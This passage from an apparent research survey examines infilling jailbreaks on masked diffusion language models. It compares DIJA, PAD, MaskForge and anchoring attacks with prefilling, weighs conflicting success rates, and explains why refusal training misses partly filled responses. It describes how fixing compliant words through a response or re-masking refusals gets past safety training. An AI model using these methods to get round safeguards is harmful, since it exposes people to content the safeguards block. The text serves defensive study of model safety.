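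That is good agreement, but it supports the harmfulness score, not the success rates in the table, which come from other judges. The comparison also uses a lower threshold than the 5 out of 5 that Wen and colleagues require elsewhere to call a response a successful jailbreak. The two kinds of score can rank attacks in opposite orders. On LLaDA and HarmBench, GPT-4o gave ReNeLLM an average score of 4.5 and DIJA 4.1, but the classifier counted 34.2% of ReNeLLM's outputs as successful and 60.0% of DIJA's.

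Ma and colleagues suspect that many successes of DIJA and PAD are nearly empty, with the model agreeing to help but leaving out the working details. Their own results give this only limited support. On JailbreakBench, DIJA's outputs on LLaDA averaged 4.48 out of 5 for harmfulness, below MaskForge's 4.87 but still high. The criticism better fits PAIR, an older attack in which a second model rewrites the request after each failure. PAIR succeeded 67.0% of the time in the same test, but its average harmfulness was only 1.31.

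Despite these disagreements, the direction and rough size of the effect are consistent across studies. On HarmBench, plain requests to Dream succeed between 0% and 8.7% of the time, depending on the study, and DIJA succeeds between 57.5% and 84.4% of the time. This gap remains whichever judge is used. However, a ten-point difference between two attacks in two different papers means very little.

### How much harm the model adds

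With DIJA, any harm the judge finds must be in the text the model generated to fill the blanks. But when the fixed text comes from an existing harmful answer, some of the harm may be in the text the attacker supplied.

In their preliminary test, Gan and colleagues measured these success rates for LLaDA on HarmBench:

| Share of the answer masked | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 97.75% |
| 50% | 97.00% |
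| 70% | 96.50% |
| 90% | 85.50% |

With 30% of the words masked, the result is close to meaningless as a measure of the model. The bakery's answer, "Beat the butter with the sugar, then fold in the cocoa and bake for forty minutes", has sixteen words. Masking 30% of them would leave about eleven, so the attacker would supply most of the recipe. At 90%, the attacker supplies only one or two words and the model has to write the rest, so a success rate of 85.5% is much better evidence that the model itself produces harmful text.

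Gan and colleagues' full method also masks any openly harmful words. With about 80% masked, its success rate on LLaDA was 76.0%, lower than in the preliminary test even with 90% masked. If the two tests otherwise match, masking the harmful words lowered the success rate by at least ten points. Either the judge had been counting some of the attacker's words as harm, or the model had been using them as clues, and we can't tell which from the success rates alone.

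The source of the answer made a larger difference. Gan and colleagues used two attacks to obtain answers from the same autoregressive model, Mistral 7B. Success on LLaDA was 76.0% with answers obtained by AutoDAN, an automated search over jailbreak prompts, and 41.3% with answers from the other attack. The target model and the masking method were the same in both cases, so a good part of the outcome depends on the quality of Mistral's answer, which the diffusion model is partly restoring.

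With MaskForge, by contrast, average success rose from 62.0% to 78.8% as Ma and colleagues increased the masked share of its partly filled responses from 10% to 90%. The most likely reason is that the two attacks leave different kinds of text visible. MaskForge keeps the structure and leaves the harmful content to the model, so more masks give the model more room to supply it. In the other attack, the visible words come from a harmful answer, so each additional mask removes a clue.

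Attribution is hardest in a test by Jeung and colleagues, who supply a nearly complete harmful response and leave out one sentence. The attack succeeded on Dream more than 60% of the time, even after several kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, but a judge reading the whole text might have reached the same verdict with the sentence still blank. However, success fell to nearly zero after the training that Jeung and colleagues propose, although the supplied text had not changed. This suggests that the judge was responding to the new sentence, unless the end-of-text tokens that this training teaches the model to produce cut off the rest before the judge saw it. The model's own contribution could be measured as the difference between the judge's scores for the text with the sentence blank and with it filled in.

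### The dispute over ordinary jailbreaks

A high success rate for infilling means more if the same models resist other attacks. If nearly any jailbreak works on LLaDA, then DIJA is just one more way past a weak defence. Researchers agree that many jailbreaks designed for autoregressive models do poorly on diffusion models, but they give three different explanations.

Wen and colleagues attribute the models' refusals to ordinary safety training. They tried PAIR and a well-known role-play prompt on diffusion and autoregressive models and found similar resistance in both groups, with Dream the safest of the diffusion models. On this view, infilling gets past the refusals because it puts the model in a situation that its training left out, and the remedy would be to add such situations to the training.

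Zhang and colleagues think the older attacks are incompatible with the new architecture. On the instruction-tuned LLaDA, PAIR scored 0% and GCG, which adds a string of characters found by optimization, scored 2%, both below the 6% for plain requests. They argue that these attacks act on one point at the start of the response, and that a model that predicts all positions at once can resist this. If they are right, a diffusion model's good record against older attacks is no evidence of safety, and infilling is just the first attack that suits the architecture. Their results for base LLaDA show a gap in this argument, though. That model, which never learned to refuse, scored 0% both on plain requests and under GCG. A base model often fails to answer requests of any kind, so some of these failures reflect neither robustness nor incompatibility.

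He and colleagues hold that the denoising process itself makes these models safer. They observed that when GCG attacked LLaDA-1.5, compliant words such as "Sure" sometimes appeared in early steps, but later steps moved the response back to a refusal. GCG succeeded 16% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for the autoregressive Llama 3 8B. To explain this, they assume that each step shrinks the probability of an unsafe response by some factor. If $D_k$ is that probability after step $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is a number below 1, the assumption and its consequence over $K$ steps are

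$$D_k \le \alpha_k D_{k-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_K \le D_0 \prod_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

Even if an attack made an unsafe response certain at the start, multiplying that probability by 0.9 at each of 32 steps would reduce it to about 3%.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends entirely on the assumption. To support that assumption, He and colleagues sampled responses at each denoising step for 100 requests and counted those without a refusal phrase. The share without one fell as denoising went on. This test has the usual weaknesses of keyword matching. In addition, predictions in the early steps are often not yet coherent sentences, so they may lack a refusal phrase simply because the text is still too garbled to contain one.

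A comparison between models is also evidence against the denoising process as the main cause. LLaDA and Dream both write by denoising, but in tests by Wen and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 43.6% of HarmBench requests to LLaDA and 1.5% to Dream. Jeung and colleagues found 77.5% and 11.0%, and He and colleagues themselves found 33% and 2%. The shared process cannot explain such a gap, but differences in training can, including Dream's start as an autoregressive model.

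Even if denoising protects against ordinary attacks, it should protect less against infilling, because the model cannot discard fixed text the way it can discard a compliant word that it predicted but did not keep. In the formula, the factors $\alpha_k$ would then be close to 1, and adding steps would not help. The PAD results fit this. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of steps from 32 to 64 on the instruction-tuned LLaDA, with the ordering words in fixed positions, the attack's success rate rose from 58.5% to 82.0%. At 256 steps it was still 76.0%.

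It is unclear how strongly diffusion models resist older attacks, because measurements of those attacks disagree even more than measurements of DIJA. Ma and colleagues report that AutoDAN succeeds on 71.5% of HarmBench requests to LLaDA, nearly as often as DIJA in their tests, and they reject the claim that older attacks fail on diffusion models. Gan and colleagues report 11.5% for AutoDAN on the same model and benchmark. Different judges are unlikely to explain the whole sixty-point gap, so the two teams probably ran the attack quite differently.

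The most useful comparison is with context nesting, an attack from He and colleagues that places the harmful request inside a larger completion task, such as a table or a piece of code. It leaves the response fully masked, so it does not use infilling. On HarmBench it succeeded on 78% of requests to LLaDA, compared with the 55% they list for DIJA, so LLaDA's refusals are weak enough that a disguised prompt can defeat them without any fixed text in the response. On Dream, context nesting succeeded on 14% and DIJA on 58%. The evidence that infilling exposes a separate weakness therefore comes mainly from Dream, which refuses most disguised requests but often fills in the masked parts of a partly written harmful response. Context nesting also got unsafe answers to 5 of 10 requests from Gemini Diffusion, a closed Google model, though ten requests are too few to estimate a rate.

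## How infilling generalizes the prefilling attack

Infilling jailbreaks extend the older prefilling attack on autoregressive models, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the response and the model continues from there. With infilling, the attacker can set words anywhere in the response, so prefilling is a special case. It is less clear how much the attacker gains from this wider choice, because the published comparisons change several things at once.

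### Prefilling on autoregressive models

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a forerunner of prefilling called prefix injection. The prompt tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, so that a refusal would not follow naturally. Yamabe and Sakuma cite this paper for prefilling, but in prefix injection the model still writes the opening itself and can refuse at the first word. Prefilling puts the opening words directly into the response, so the model can't refuse there.

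Later that year, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, compared an opening that was only an agreeable phrase with one that continued into the answer and stopped mid-sentence. They expected a model that starts mid-sentence to have trouble switching to a refusal. For the bakery's secret recipe, the short opening might be "Of course, here is the recipe." The longer one would add "First, beat the".

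They tried both on chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 and on Vicuna, another open chatbot, using 485 harmful requests. One of the researchers judged the responses in the first row below, and Meta's Llama Guard classified the others.

| Model | Plain request | Agreeable phrase | Opening that stops mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.4% | 35.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 22.9% | 51.1% |
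| Vicuna 7B | 6.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1.2% | 85.0% | 85.8% |

On Llama 2, the few extra words more than doubled the success rate. On Vicuna, the agreeable phrase alone was enough. A helper model wrote each opening in about a second, while methods that search for an adversarial prompt could take an hour or two per request. But Vega and colleagues measured only whether the model complied, and some of the successful answers were vague or possibly wrong.

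Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion used prefilling to attack commercial models in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024). Citing this work, Wen and colleagues say that Anthropic's interface let customers supply the start of Claude's response, while OpenAI's did not.

A more recent experiment shows how much the position of priming text matters. *Intrinsic Model Weaknesses* (2025) tested the same kind of text in the user's message, where it had a low success rate, and in the model's own response, where the rate reached 100%. Prefilling therefore still worked very well in early 2025, at least on the models tested, but this result is little evidence about models released in 2026.

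*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation for why prefilling works. As Jeung and colleagues summarize it, safety training in autoregressive models mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, which Qi and colleagues call shallow alignment. In the bakery's case, training would make "I'm sorry" a very likely opening but change little about what the model writes after "First, beat the". An attacker who supplies the opening starts the model where its predictions are close to those of a model without safety training.

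### From opening words to any subset

If the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens of an $L$-token response to the request $q$ as $f^1, \dots, f^k$, an autoregressive model writes the remainder with probability

$$P_\theta(r^{k+1}, \dots, r^L \mid q, f^1, \dots, f^k) = \prod_{i=k+1}^{L} p_\theta(r^i \mid q, f^1, \dots, f^k, r^{k+1}, \dots, r^{i-1})$$

In a prefilling attack, the model generates as usual, but continues from an opening the attacker wrote. In the notation used earlier for infilling, the set of fixed positions is $F = \{1, \dots, k\}$, and the attacker chooses only $k$ and the words. Infilling allows any $F \subseteq \{1, \dots, L\}$.

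The second set of choices is far larger. The bakery's sixteen-word answer has 15 openings that leave something for the model to write, but 65,534 ways to fix some of its words and leave others blank. Most of these are useless to an attacker. Still, every opening is also a permitted choice of $F$, which gives a simple inequality. If $A(F, f)$ is the probability that an attack succeeds on a given masked diffusion model when it fixes the words $f$ at the positions $F$, then

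$$\max_{F,\,f} A(F, f) \;\ge\; \max_{k,\,f} A(\{1, \dots, k\}, f)$$

with the same limit on the number of fixed words on both sides. The best infilling attack on a model is therefore at least as strong as the best prefilling attack on it. This does not hold for every infilling attack. DIJA or PAD can lose to a well-chosen opening, and sometimes they do.

### What text after a gap adds

The response to a request for the bakery's recipe might start in either of these forms:

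| Form | Response before generation | The same response with a refusal in the first gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | The cake starts with ____ | The cake starts with a recipe I'm not able to share. |
| Infilling | The cake starts with ____. The baker then adds ____ and bakes it for ____. | The cake starts with a recipe I'm not able to share. The baker then adds ____ and bakes it for ____. |

The prefilled response can end there as a good refusal. In the infilled response, the model has refused in the first gap, but two more gaps remain in a sentence written as if the recipe were already under way. The model can still refuse in both, but the resulting text would be strange, and the model learned from text that mostly makes sense.

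Autoregressive models can show exactly what the later words add. Let $r^{<i}$ be everything before position $i$, both fixed words and new ones, with $B$ again the blank positions. By the rules of conditional probability, the chance of a particular filling $r^B$, given all the fixed text, is

$$P_\theta(r^B \mid q, f) \;\propto\; \prod_{i \in B} p_\theta(r^i \mid q, r^{<i}) \;\times\; \prod_{j \in F} p_\theta(f^j \mid q, r^{<j})$$

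The product over $B$ is the probability of filling the blanks from left to right. The product over $F$ measures how well the fixed words fit what comes before them. In prefilling, all the fixed words come before all the blanks, so the product over $F$ is the same for every filling and cancels. When fixed words follow a blank, the product is larger for fillings that make those words more likely, which makes these fillings more probable.

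In an invented example, the model, given only "The cake starts with", might assign a probability of 90% to a refusal and 10% to a list of ingredients. If the fixed sentence after the gap is a hundred times as likely to follow ingredients as to follow a refusal, the relative weights become 0.9 and 10, and the probability of ingredients rises to about 92%, even though the words before the gap are the same.

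An autoregressive model defines this distribution but cannot sample from it efficiently. With ten blanks and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an exact calculation would have to compare about $10^{47}$ fillings. Software could force the later words into place when the model reaches them, but the model would already have filled the gap without conditioning on them. A masked diffusion model, trained on texts with gaps, can compute an approximate answer in one pass. Infilling is thus distinctive because it lets later text influence earlier text with almost no extra computation.

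Yamabe and Sakuma observed this influence directly by giving LLaDA one harmful request, placing a single word in the middle of an otherwise masked response, and adding up the probability of nine common refusal phrases. Ordering words such as "Finally" lowered the total most. Some irrelevant words, including "mountain", also lowered it, while words for weapons and explosives did not do so consistently, probably because they also occur in refusals. The test used only one request, so the ranking of individual words means little. But a word in the middle of an autoregressive response cannot affect the opening, because the model generates the opening first.

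Their anchoring attack is a broader test, with 100 requests. When it left about one token of an existing harmful answer in a 128-token response, LLaDA's harmful-answer rate rose from 2.0% to 17.3% on average over three runs. (The 21% in their introduction is for the same setting.) Four tokens raised it to 44.0%. The procedure chose the positions at random, so a single token would come first in the response less than 1% of the time. A few words can therefore raise the harmful-answer rate substantially without being at the start.

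Fixed text seems to affect mostly the blanks near it, so an attacker can influence more of the response by spreading that text out. Scattered words put every part of the response near text that presupposes an answer, while an opening is near only the first few blanks.

### Does the extra freedom matter?

Three published comparisons address this, but all are confounded. In the most direct test of spreading, Wen and colleagues ran DIJA against LLaDA on HarmBench requests, keeping the total at 50 masks while varying the number of gaps they were divided into.

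| Number of gaps | Average masks per gap | Evaluator rate | Keyword rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 31.5% | 62.3% |
| 2 | 25 | 48.5% | 85.1% |
| 3 | about 17 | 55.5% | 96.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 53.0% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 5 | 43.5% | 87.5% |

Going from one gap to three added 24 points, far more than chance would explain with 400 requests. Wen and colleagues conclude that the fixed words between the gaps steer the model, and that with ten gaps, each is too short to hold much useful content.

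The three-gap row is odd, however, because both of its rates are identical to DIJA's main results with the same helper model, and that experiment had no limit of 50 masks. The gaps in that experiment averaged 28.5 masks, so three would hold about 85. Perhaps Wen and colleagues reused the main result instead of running a new test. The finding does not depend on this row, since two gaps already beat one by 17 points.

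A harder problem is that adding gaps also adds fixed phrases between them, so the gain could come from the number of fixed words, their positions, or the shorter gaps. The one-gap version also isn't necessarily a prefilling attack, since it can have fixed text after the gap.

Zhang and colleagues included a prefilling attack in their tests of PAD. The prefilling attack puts an agreeable phrase at the start of the response. PAD also fixes text at the start, but it uses ordering words and places more of them later in the response.

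| Model | Plain request | Prefilling | PAD, best wording | PAD, other three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 0% | 34% | 90% | 20% to 48% |
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 6% | 70% | 86% | 18% to 74% |
| MMaDA, base | 58% | 88% | 91% | 58% to 76% |
| MMaDA, tuned for reasoning | 48% | 52% | 97% | 76% to 82% |

With its best wording, PAD beats prefilling on all four models, but its other wordings do worse than prefilling in six of twelve cases. On the instruction-tuned LLaDA, which has the clearest record of refusing among these models, the four PAD wordings average 56%, 14 points below prefilling. Zhang and colleagues compared the best of four PAD wordings with a single prefilling wording, which gives PAD an advantage unrelated to position. If each sample had 50 requests, as seems likely from the figures, the best wording's 16-point lead on the instruction-tuned LLaDA is a difference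 of only eight requests.

Prefilling is thus an exception to the resistance to older attacks reported by both Zhang and colleagues and He and colleagues. Like infilling, it fixes part of the response, whereas the older attacks that failed on LLaDA changed only the prompt.

Jeung and colleagues compared prefilling with DIJA on the released versions of three models, using the first 160 requests in HarmBench. They took the prefilled openings from a public dataset.

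| Model | Plain request | Prefilling | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 14.6% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 12.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| Dream | 0.2% | 64.0% | 84.4% |

DIJA leads on every model by 13 to 20 points, but prefilling alone produces at least three quarters of the rise from plain requests to DIJA. On these models, most of the rise comes from fixing any compliant text at all, and being able to fix words beyond the start of the response adds less.

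That smaller amount may not be due to position either. DIJA and the prefilling attack differ in how many words they fix, what those words say, and probably how long the finished response is. Jeung and colleagues also ran DIJA with its original code and prefilling with a separate toolkit. A fair test would keep the number of fixed words and the response length the same, and move the words from the opening to positions throughout the response. The closest experiment is by Gan and colleagues, who found that scattered words did better than unbroken stretches. But scattering also changed which words were visible, and the unbroken stretches did not have to be at the start.

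The difference between the two attacks becomes clearer when developers train the models further. Jeung and colleagues gave LLaDA and Dream more refusal training and repeated both attacks on three sets of requests:

| Model after more refusal training | Attack | HarmBench | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Prefilling | 65.8% | 82.5% | 70.0% |
| LLaDA | DIJA | 79.6% | 80.0% | 61.3% |
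| Dream | Prefilling | 34.4% | 33.8% | 48.8% |
| Dream | DIJA | 85.4% | 81.3% | 67.5% |

On LLaDA, prefilling did slightly better than DIJA on AdvBench and clearly better on JailbreakBench. This is consistent with the inequality above, which applies to the best possible infilling attack and not to DIJA in particular. The extra training had hardly made LLaDA more resistant to prefilling, so an attacker had little need for another kind of attack.

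On Dream, the same kind of training cut the success rate of prefilling on HarmBench from 64.0% to 34.4% but did not reduce DIJA's. Training on preferences between responses widened the gap, with prefilling down to 12.7% and DIJA still at 68.1%. So a model can learn to recover from a bad opening and still be vulnerable to attacks that fix text elsewhere. This is the best evidence that infilling is more than prefilling, because both attacks were tested on the same model before and after the same training. However, the two attacks also differ in the wording of the text they fix, which could account for part of the gap.

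### Where the analogy breaks down

An autoregressive model always writes the end of its own response, so although it cannot delete a bad opening, it can follow it with a refusal. Vega and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2 began to answer and then immediately declined, without having revealed anything substantial. They labelled that response safe, but they labelled others harmful despite a later refusal, because the refusal makes no difference to an attacker who already has the answer.

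Late apologies may have been fairly common. For 31% of Llama 2 7B's responses to the stronger attack, the human judge found harm and Llama Guard did not. Vega and colleagues think the classifier relied too much on apologetic phrases in otherwise harmful answers.

A masked diffusion model can likewise switch to a refusal if the attacker fixes only the opening. If the attacker also fixes text near the end, any refusal has to go into a gap, with compliant text after it. The gap is usually large enough for one, since DIJA's gaps average 28.5 tokens and a short refusal needs only about ten. When Wen and colleagues cut the gaps to five tokens each, which leaves little room for a refusal, the attack became less successful.

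Wen and colleagues argue that parallel decoding makes another difference: software can check an autoregressive response as it grows and reject a harmful continuation, while a diffusion model fills many blanks at once and leaves no opportunity to intervene. This seems overstated, because a diffusion model also works in steps, and software could inspect the text between them. DIJA also doesn't depend on filling many blanks at once. Yamabe and Sakuma measured a success rate of 92.0% for DIJA on LLaDA with their default setting, which adds one token per step.

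According to Yamabe and Sakuma, the main difference is which tokens the model generates early. An autoregressive model commits to the first words of its response first, whereas a masked diffusion model can fill in tokens anywhere in the response during its first denoising steps. They describe the resulting weakness as similar to the one that prefilling exploits, except that it depends on the order of the denoising steps rather than the order of the words. A compliant word near the end can have the effect of a compliant opening if it is in place before the rest.

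This changes what shallow alignment means. Jeung and colleagues adapted the test that Qi and colleagues had used on autoregressive models. They took 150 harmful requests with harmful responses from the base version of LLaDA, and revealed each response one token at a time. At every step they compared the predictions of a fine-tuned model with those of the base model for the next position to be filled:

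$$\Delta_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid q, r^{G})\;\big\|\;p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid q, r^{G})\big)$$

Here $G$ is the set of $k-1$ positions already filled, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose the tuned model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "sure" 0.1, and the base model reverses these probabilities. The divergence is then about 1.76. If both models assign the same probabilities to the next word once "First, beat the" is visible, the divergence falls to zero. For an autoregressive model, $G$ can only be $\{1, \dots, k-1\}$, so this test generalizes the original one just as infilling generalizes prefilling.

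Jeung and colleagues filled in the responses from left to right, in order of confidence, and at random. In all three cases, the divergence for LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 was high in the first few steps and then dropped quickly. In the random order, the early tokens were scattered across the response, so the opening words alone cannot explain the drop. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly changed what these models do when almost all of the response is still masked.

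The comparison covers everything that fine-tuning changed, not only refusals. Some decline would also be expected on harmless text, because more context leaves less room for the two models' predictions to differ. But a version of LLaDA-1.5 with further safety training kept a large divergence throughout, so the decline is not inevitable.

The order of steps also lets an attacker who controls the software mask a refusal again after the model has begun to decline, which prefilling does not allow. Singh argues in *Re-Mask and Redirect* that this can undo the refusal because safety training in diffusion models relies on kept tokens being permanent.

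## Why refusal training does not cover infilling

Refusal training changes what a model does when it starts from a blank response, and an infilling jailbreak starts it somewhere else. Most researchers who study these attacks explain them in roughly this way. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Refusal training makes a refusal likely when the response is blank.
2. An infilling jailbreak starts from a response that already contains compliant words.
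3. Making compliance unlikely from a blank response need not make it unlikely from a partly compliant one.

"Compliant words" here means any words that fit an answer better than a refusal, including harmless ones such as "First". The first premise holds for the released versions of LLaDA and Dream, which refuse most plain requests. The second follows from how the attacks work. The argument depends mainly on the third.

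### Two starting points

Yamabe and Sakuma express the third premise as an inequality. Let $b$ be a blank response, $z$ a partly filled response that contains compliant words, and $r$ a harmful answer to the request $q$. Then

$$P_\theta(r \mid q, z) \;>\; P_\theta(r \mid q, b)$$

On their account, ordinary safety training lowers the probability of a harmful output when the response starts blank. That probability is only a lower bound on the probability when the response is partly filled, so lowering it does not force the other down. If it were an upper bound, lowering it far enough would make the partly filled case safe too.

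The inequality removes a guarantee, but it doesn't show that the left-hand side stays high in practice. To see how it could, split the right-hand side according to the state $z$ that the model has reached after some number of steps:

$$P_\theta(r \mid q, b) = \sum_{z} P_\theta(z \mid q, b)\; P_\theta(r \mid q, z)$$

The factor $P_\theta(z \mid q, b)$ is the chance that the model reaches $z$ on its own, and $P_\theta(r \mid q, z)$ is the chance that it continues from there to the harmful answer. Training can reduce the sum by shrinking either factor. If the bakery's chatbot nearly always begins to refuse, it almost never reaches a state containing "First, beat the", so the sum is tiny even if the chatbot would readily continue from that state. An attacker who fixes those words bypasses the first factor, leaving only the second to prevent the harmful answer.

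### A toy calculation

Suppose that after training the chatbot gives away the recipe with probability 0.01 and otherwise refuses. An attacker fixes a fragment that occurs in 50% of compliant answers and 0.01% of refusals. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{comply} \mid \text{fragment}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.0001} = \frac{0.005}{0.005099} \approx 0.98$$

The fragment is 5,000 times as common in answers as in refusals, which easily outweighs odds of 99 to 1 against compliance. More training of the same kind would help, but slowly:

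| Compliance from a blank response | Compliance given the fragment |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 5% |

Ordinary benchmarks could not distinguish the lower rows of this table. Wen and colleagues found zero successes in 400 plain requests to Dream on HarmBench, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.7%. At that rate, the fragment would still raise compliance to 97%, so a perfect score on plain requests is weak evidence about infilling.

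The result also depends on how rare the fragment is in refusals. If it occurred in 10% of them, compliance would rise only from 1% to about 5%. This fits the earlier finding that words for weapons did not reliably lower the probability of a refusal, since refusals often name what was requested.

An ideal masked diffusion model would follow this calculation. *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024) proves that such a model has to learn the probability of each token in clean text given the visible tokens, multiplied by a factor that depends only on time. These probabilities obey Bayes' rule.

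A trained network need not obey it exactly. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that a masked model's predictions have more free numbers than a single distribution over texts. For example, a vocabulary of two words allows four two-word texts, and three numbers fix their probabilities because the four must add up to 1. But a masked model predicts each of the two positions given each of two possible neighbours, which makes four free numbers, and the architecture doesn't force these to agree with any one set of text probabilities.

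LLaDA may depart from the rule with the word "mountain". The word is presumably rare in both harmful instructions and refusals, so it should be weak evidence either way, yet it lowered the probability of refusal phrases in Yamabe and Sakuma's test. They suggest that such a word takes the model outside the range of refusals it saw in training.

Bayes' rule can also give no answer for a harmful request. If the fine-tuning data contain only refusals of such requests, the fragment never follows one of them, and the rule gives zero divided by zero. The loss then sets no target for that state, so the network's output depends on what it learned from pre-training and from ordinary instructions, where "First, beat the" leads to a recipe. The toy figure of 98% is therefore only an illustration. The real figure could be higher or lower, and different training could change it.

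### The random-masking objection

The main objection to this argument is that masked diffusion models also train on partly filled responses, because fine-tuning masks responses at random rates. This fairly corrects Yamabe and Sakuma, who write as if standard training always began from a fully masked response.

LLaDA's fine-tuning shows why refusal training does not cover infilling, despite the objection. Nie and colleagues either keep each token of the reference response or mask it, and never replace it with another. So when the reference is a refusal, every visible response token comes from that refusal.

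Refusal training masks tokens in many different positions, but it includes no examples of compliant text next to a harmful request. A ten-token refusal has 1,024 possible mask patterns, and training on all of them would still not include a case where the request is followed by "First, beat the".

Words such as "with" and "for" also occur in refusals, so a response showing only one of them resembles the training data. But an attack that fixes such words at scattered positions in a long response creates a state that refusal examples lack, because few refusals have those words in those positions.

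Padding makes the difference in content larger. Nie and colleagues extend short responses with end-of-text tokens to match the longest response in the batch, and treat this padding as part of the response. If a ten-token refusal shares a batch with a 200-token answer, 190 of the refusal's positions hold end-of-text tokens. At a masking rate of one half, the input contains about five unmasked tokens of the refusal and 95 of padding. In an infilling attack, those padding positions hold ordinary words and masks.

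Newer training recipes change the masking. For iLLaDA, Nie and colleagues dropped the padding and masked the request as well as the response. For LLaDA2.0, Bie and colleagues trained on each masked text together with a copy in which the masked and visible tokens were swapped. But both recipes start from a clean reference response, so every visible response token in a refusal example still comes from a refusal.

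Partly masked refusals may also teach a model very little. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) make this argument about autoregressive models in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, to explain why safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. When the model gives the correct token probability $p$, training pushes up that token's score with a gradient of size $1 - p$. Suppose a model without safety training gives "I'm sorry" a probability of 0.02 as the opening of its response, so the gradient there is 0.98. Once "I'm sorry, but I" is visible, the same model might give "can't" a probability of 0.97, and the gradient falls to 0.03. The model could already continue a refusal, so training changes little after the opening.

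Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this. If the base model gives every later token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, then at the start of training the gradient of its later predictions is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the network's parameters affect its scores. Their measurements don't meet this condition. For 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, they tracked the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token of each response. It rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to about 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ the bound is $C$, which doesn't guarantee that later gradients are small. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the measurements as support for a weaker version of the idea.

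The softer version should apply to masked diffusion models too, although Lyu and colleagues did not test any. Almost any language model can fill the gap in "I'm ____, but I can't help with that." Refusal examples probably change the model most when nearly everything is masked, and those examples are the least like an infilling attack.

Jeung and colleagues provide the most direct test of the objection. Their refusal training used random masking rates, so it should have protected the models against DIJA if partly filled refusals were enough. But DIJA's success rate on HarmBench hardly changed on LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 or Dream. The researchers then applied the same random masking to harmful answers and trained the model to put an end-of-text token in every gap. DIJA's success rate on LLaDA fell to 1.3%. This second method changed both the visible words and the target, so the visible words may not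 explain the whole drop. But both methods used the same kind of masking, so a shortage of mask patterns cannot explain why refusal training failed.

Preference optimization is an informative middle case. Because the software randomly masks both responses in each pair, the model does see partly filled harmful answers, and training lowers the probability of the hidden words in them. If missing content is the problem, this should help more than refusal examples do. In the same HarmBench tests of DIJA, it did:

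| Model | As released | Refusal training | Preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 82.9% | 79.6% | 45.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 82.7% | 80.6% | 72.5% |
| Dream | 84.4% | 85.4% | 68.1% |

The rates are still high, perhaps because the loss makes compliant words less likely in a gap without teaching the model to put a refusal there. The two methods also used different data, so the comparison isn't exact. For LLaDA2.0, Bie and colleagues likewise compute preferences over masked tokens. This could partly explain why LLaDA2.0-mini resisted DIJA so well in Ma and colleagues' tests, if the preference data included harmful requests.

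### Where fine-tuning stops making a difference

The effect of safety training fades quickly as compliant text accumulates. In Jeung and colleagues' divergence test, the fine-tuned models' predictions converged with those of base LLaDA after the first few steps, in all three filling orders.

Every token revealed in this test comes from a harmful answer, so the test passes through exactly the states that refusal examples leave out. In those states, the fine-tuned model goes back to behaving much like the base model. Jeung and colleagues conclude that DIJA in effect starts the model several steps into this process, when most of the difference between the two models has gone.

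How harmful a return to base behaviour is depends on how the base model responds to unsafe requests. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found that base LLaDA gave unsafe answers to 86.3% of plain StrongREJECT requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Zhang and colleagues had measured 0% for the same model on AdvBench. The two teams used different requests and judges, and base models answer requests inconsistently. Even so, a return to base behaviour at least removes the trained refusal.

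Each step of the divergence test both adds a compliant word and brings the response closer to completion, so the test cannot show which of the two makes the models converge. Revealing refusals instead of harmful answers is the obvious control, but it might not settle the question. If base models continue a refusal as readily as Lyu and colleagues found, the base and fine-tuned models would converge there too, and both would be refusing. A small divergence shows that fine-tuning no longer makes a difference at that point, but it doesn't show whether the output is safe.

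Yamabe and Sakuma's anchoring test measures the output itself. The columns of the table show roughly how many tokens of an existing harmful answer the attack leaves in a 128-token response. Each figure is an average over three runs. With about 16 tokens left in, the attack succeeds more than 80% of the time on the released versions of all three models they tested.

| Model and extra training | No tokens | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
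|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, as released | 2.0% | 17.3% | 44.0% | 68.7% | 88.7% | 96.7% |
| LLaDA, supervised safety training | 8.3% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 66.7% | 87.7% | 96.3% |
| LLaDA, preference optimization | 4.3% | 10.0% | 26.0% | 51.7% | 81.7% | 95.3% |
| LLaDA, reward training from blank responses | 1.7% | 7.3% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 76.7% | 92.3% |
| MMaDA, as released | 79.7% | 90.0% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 98.3% | 99.0% |
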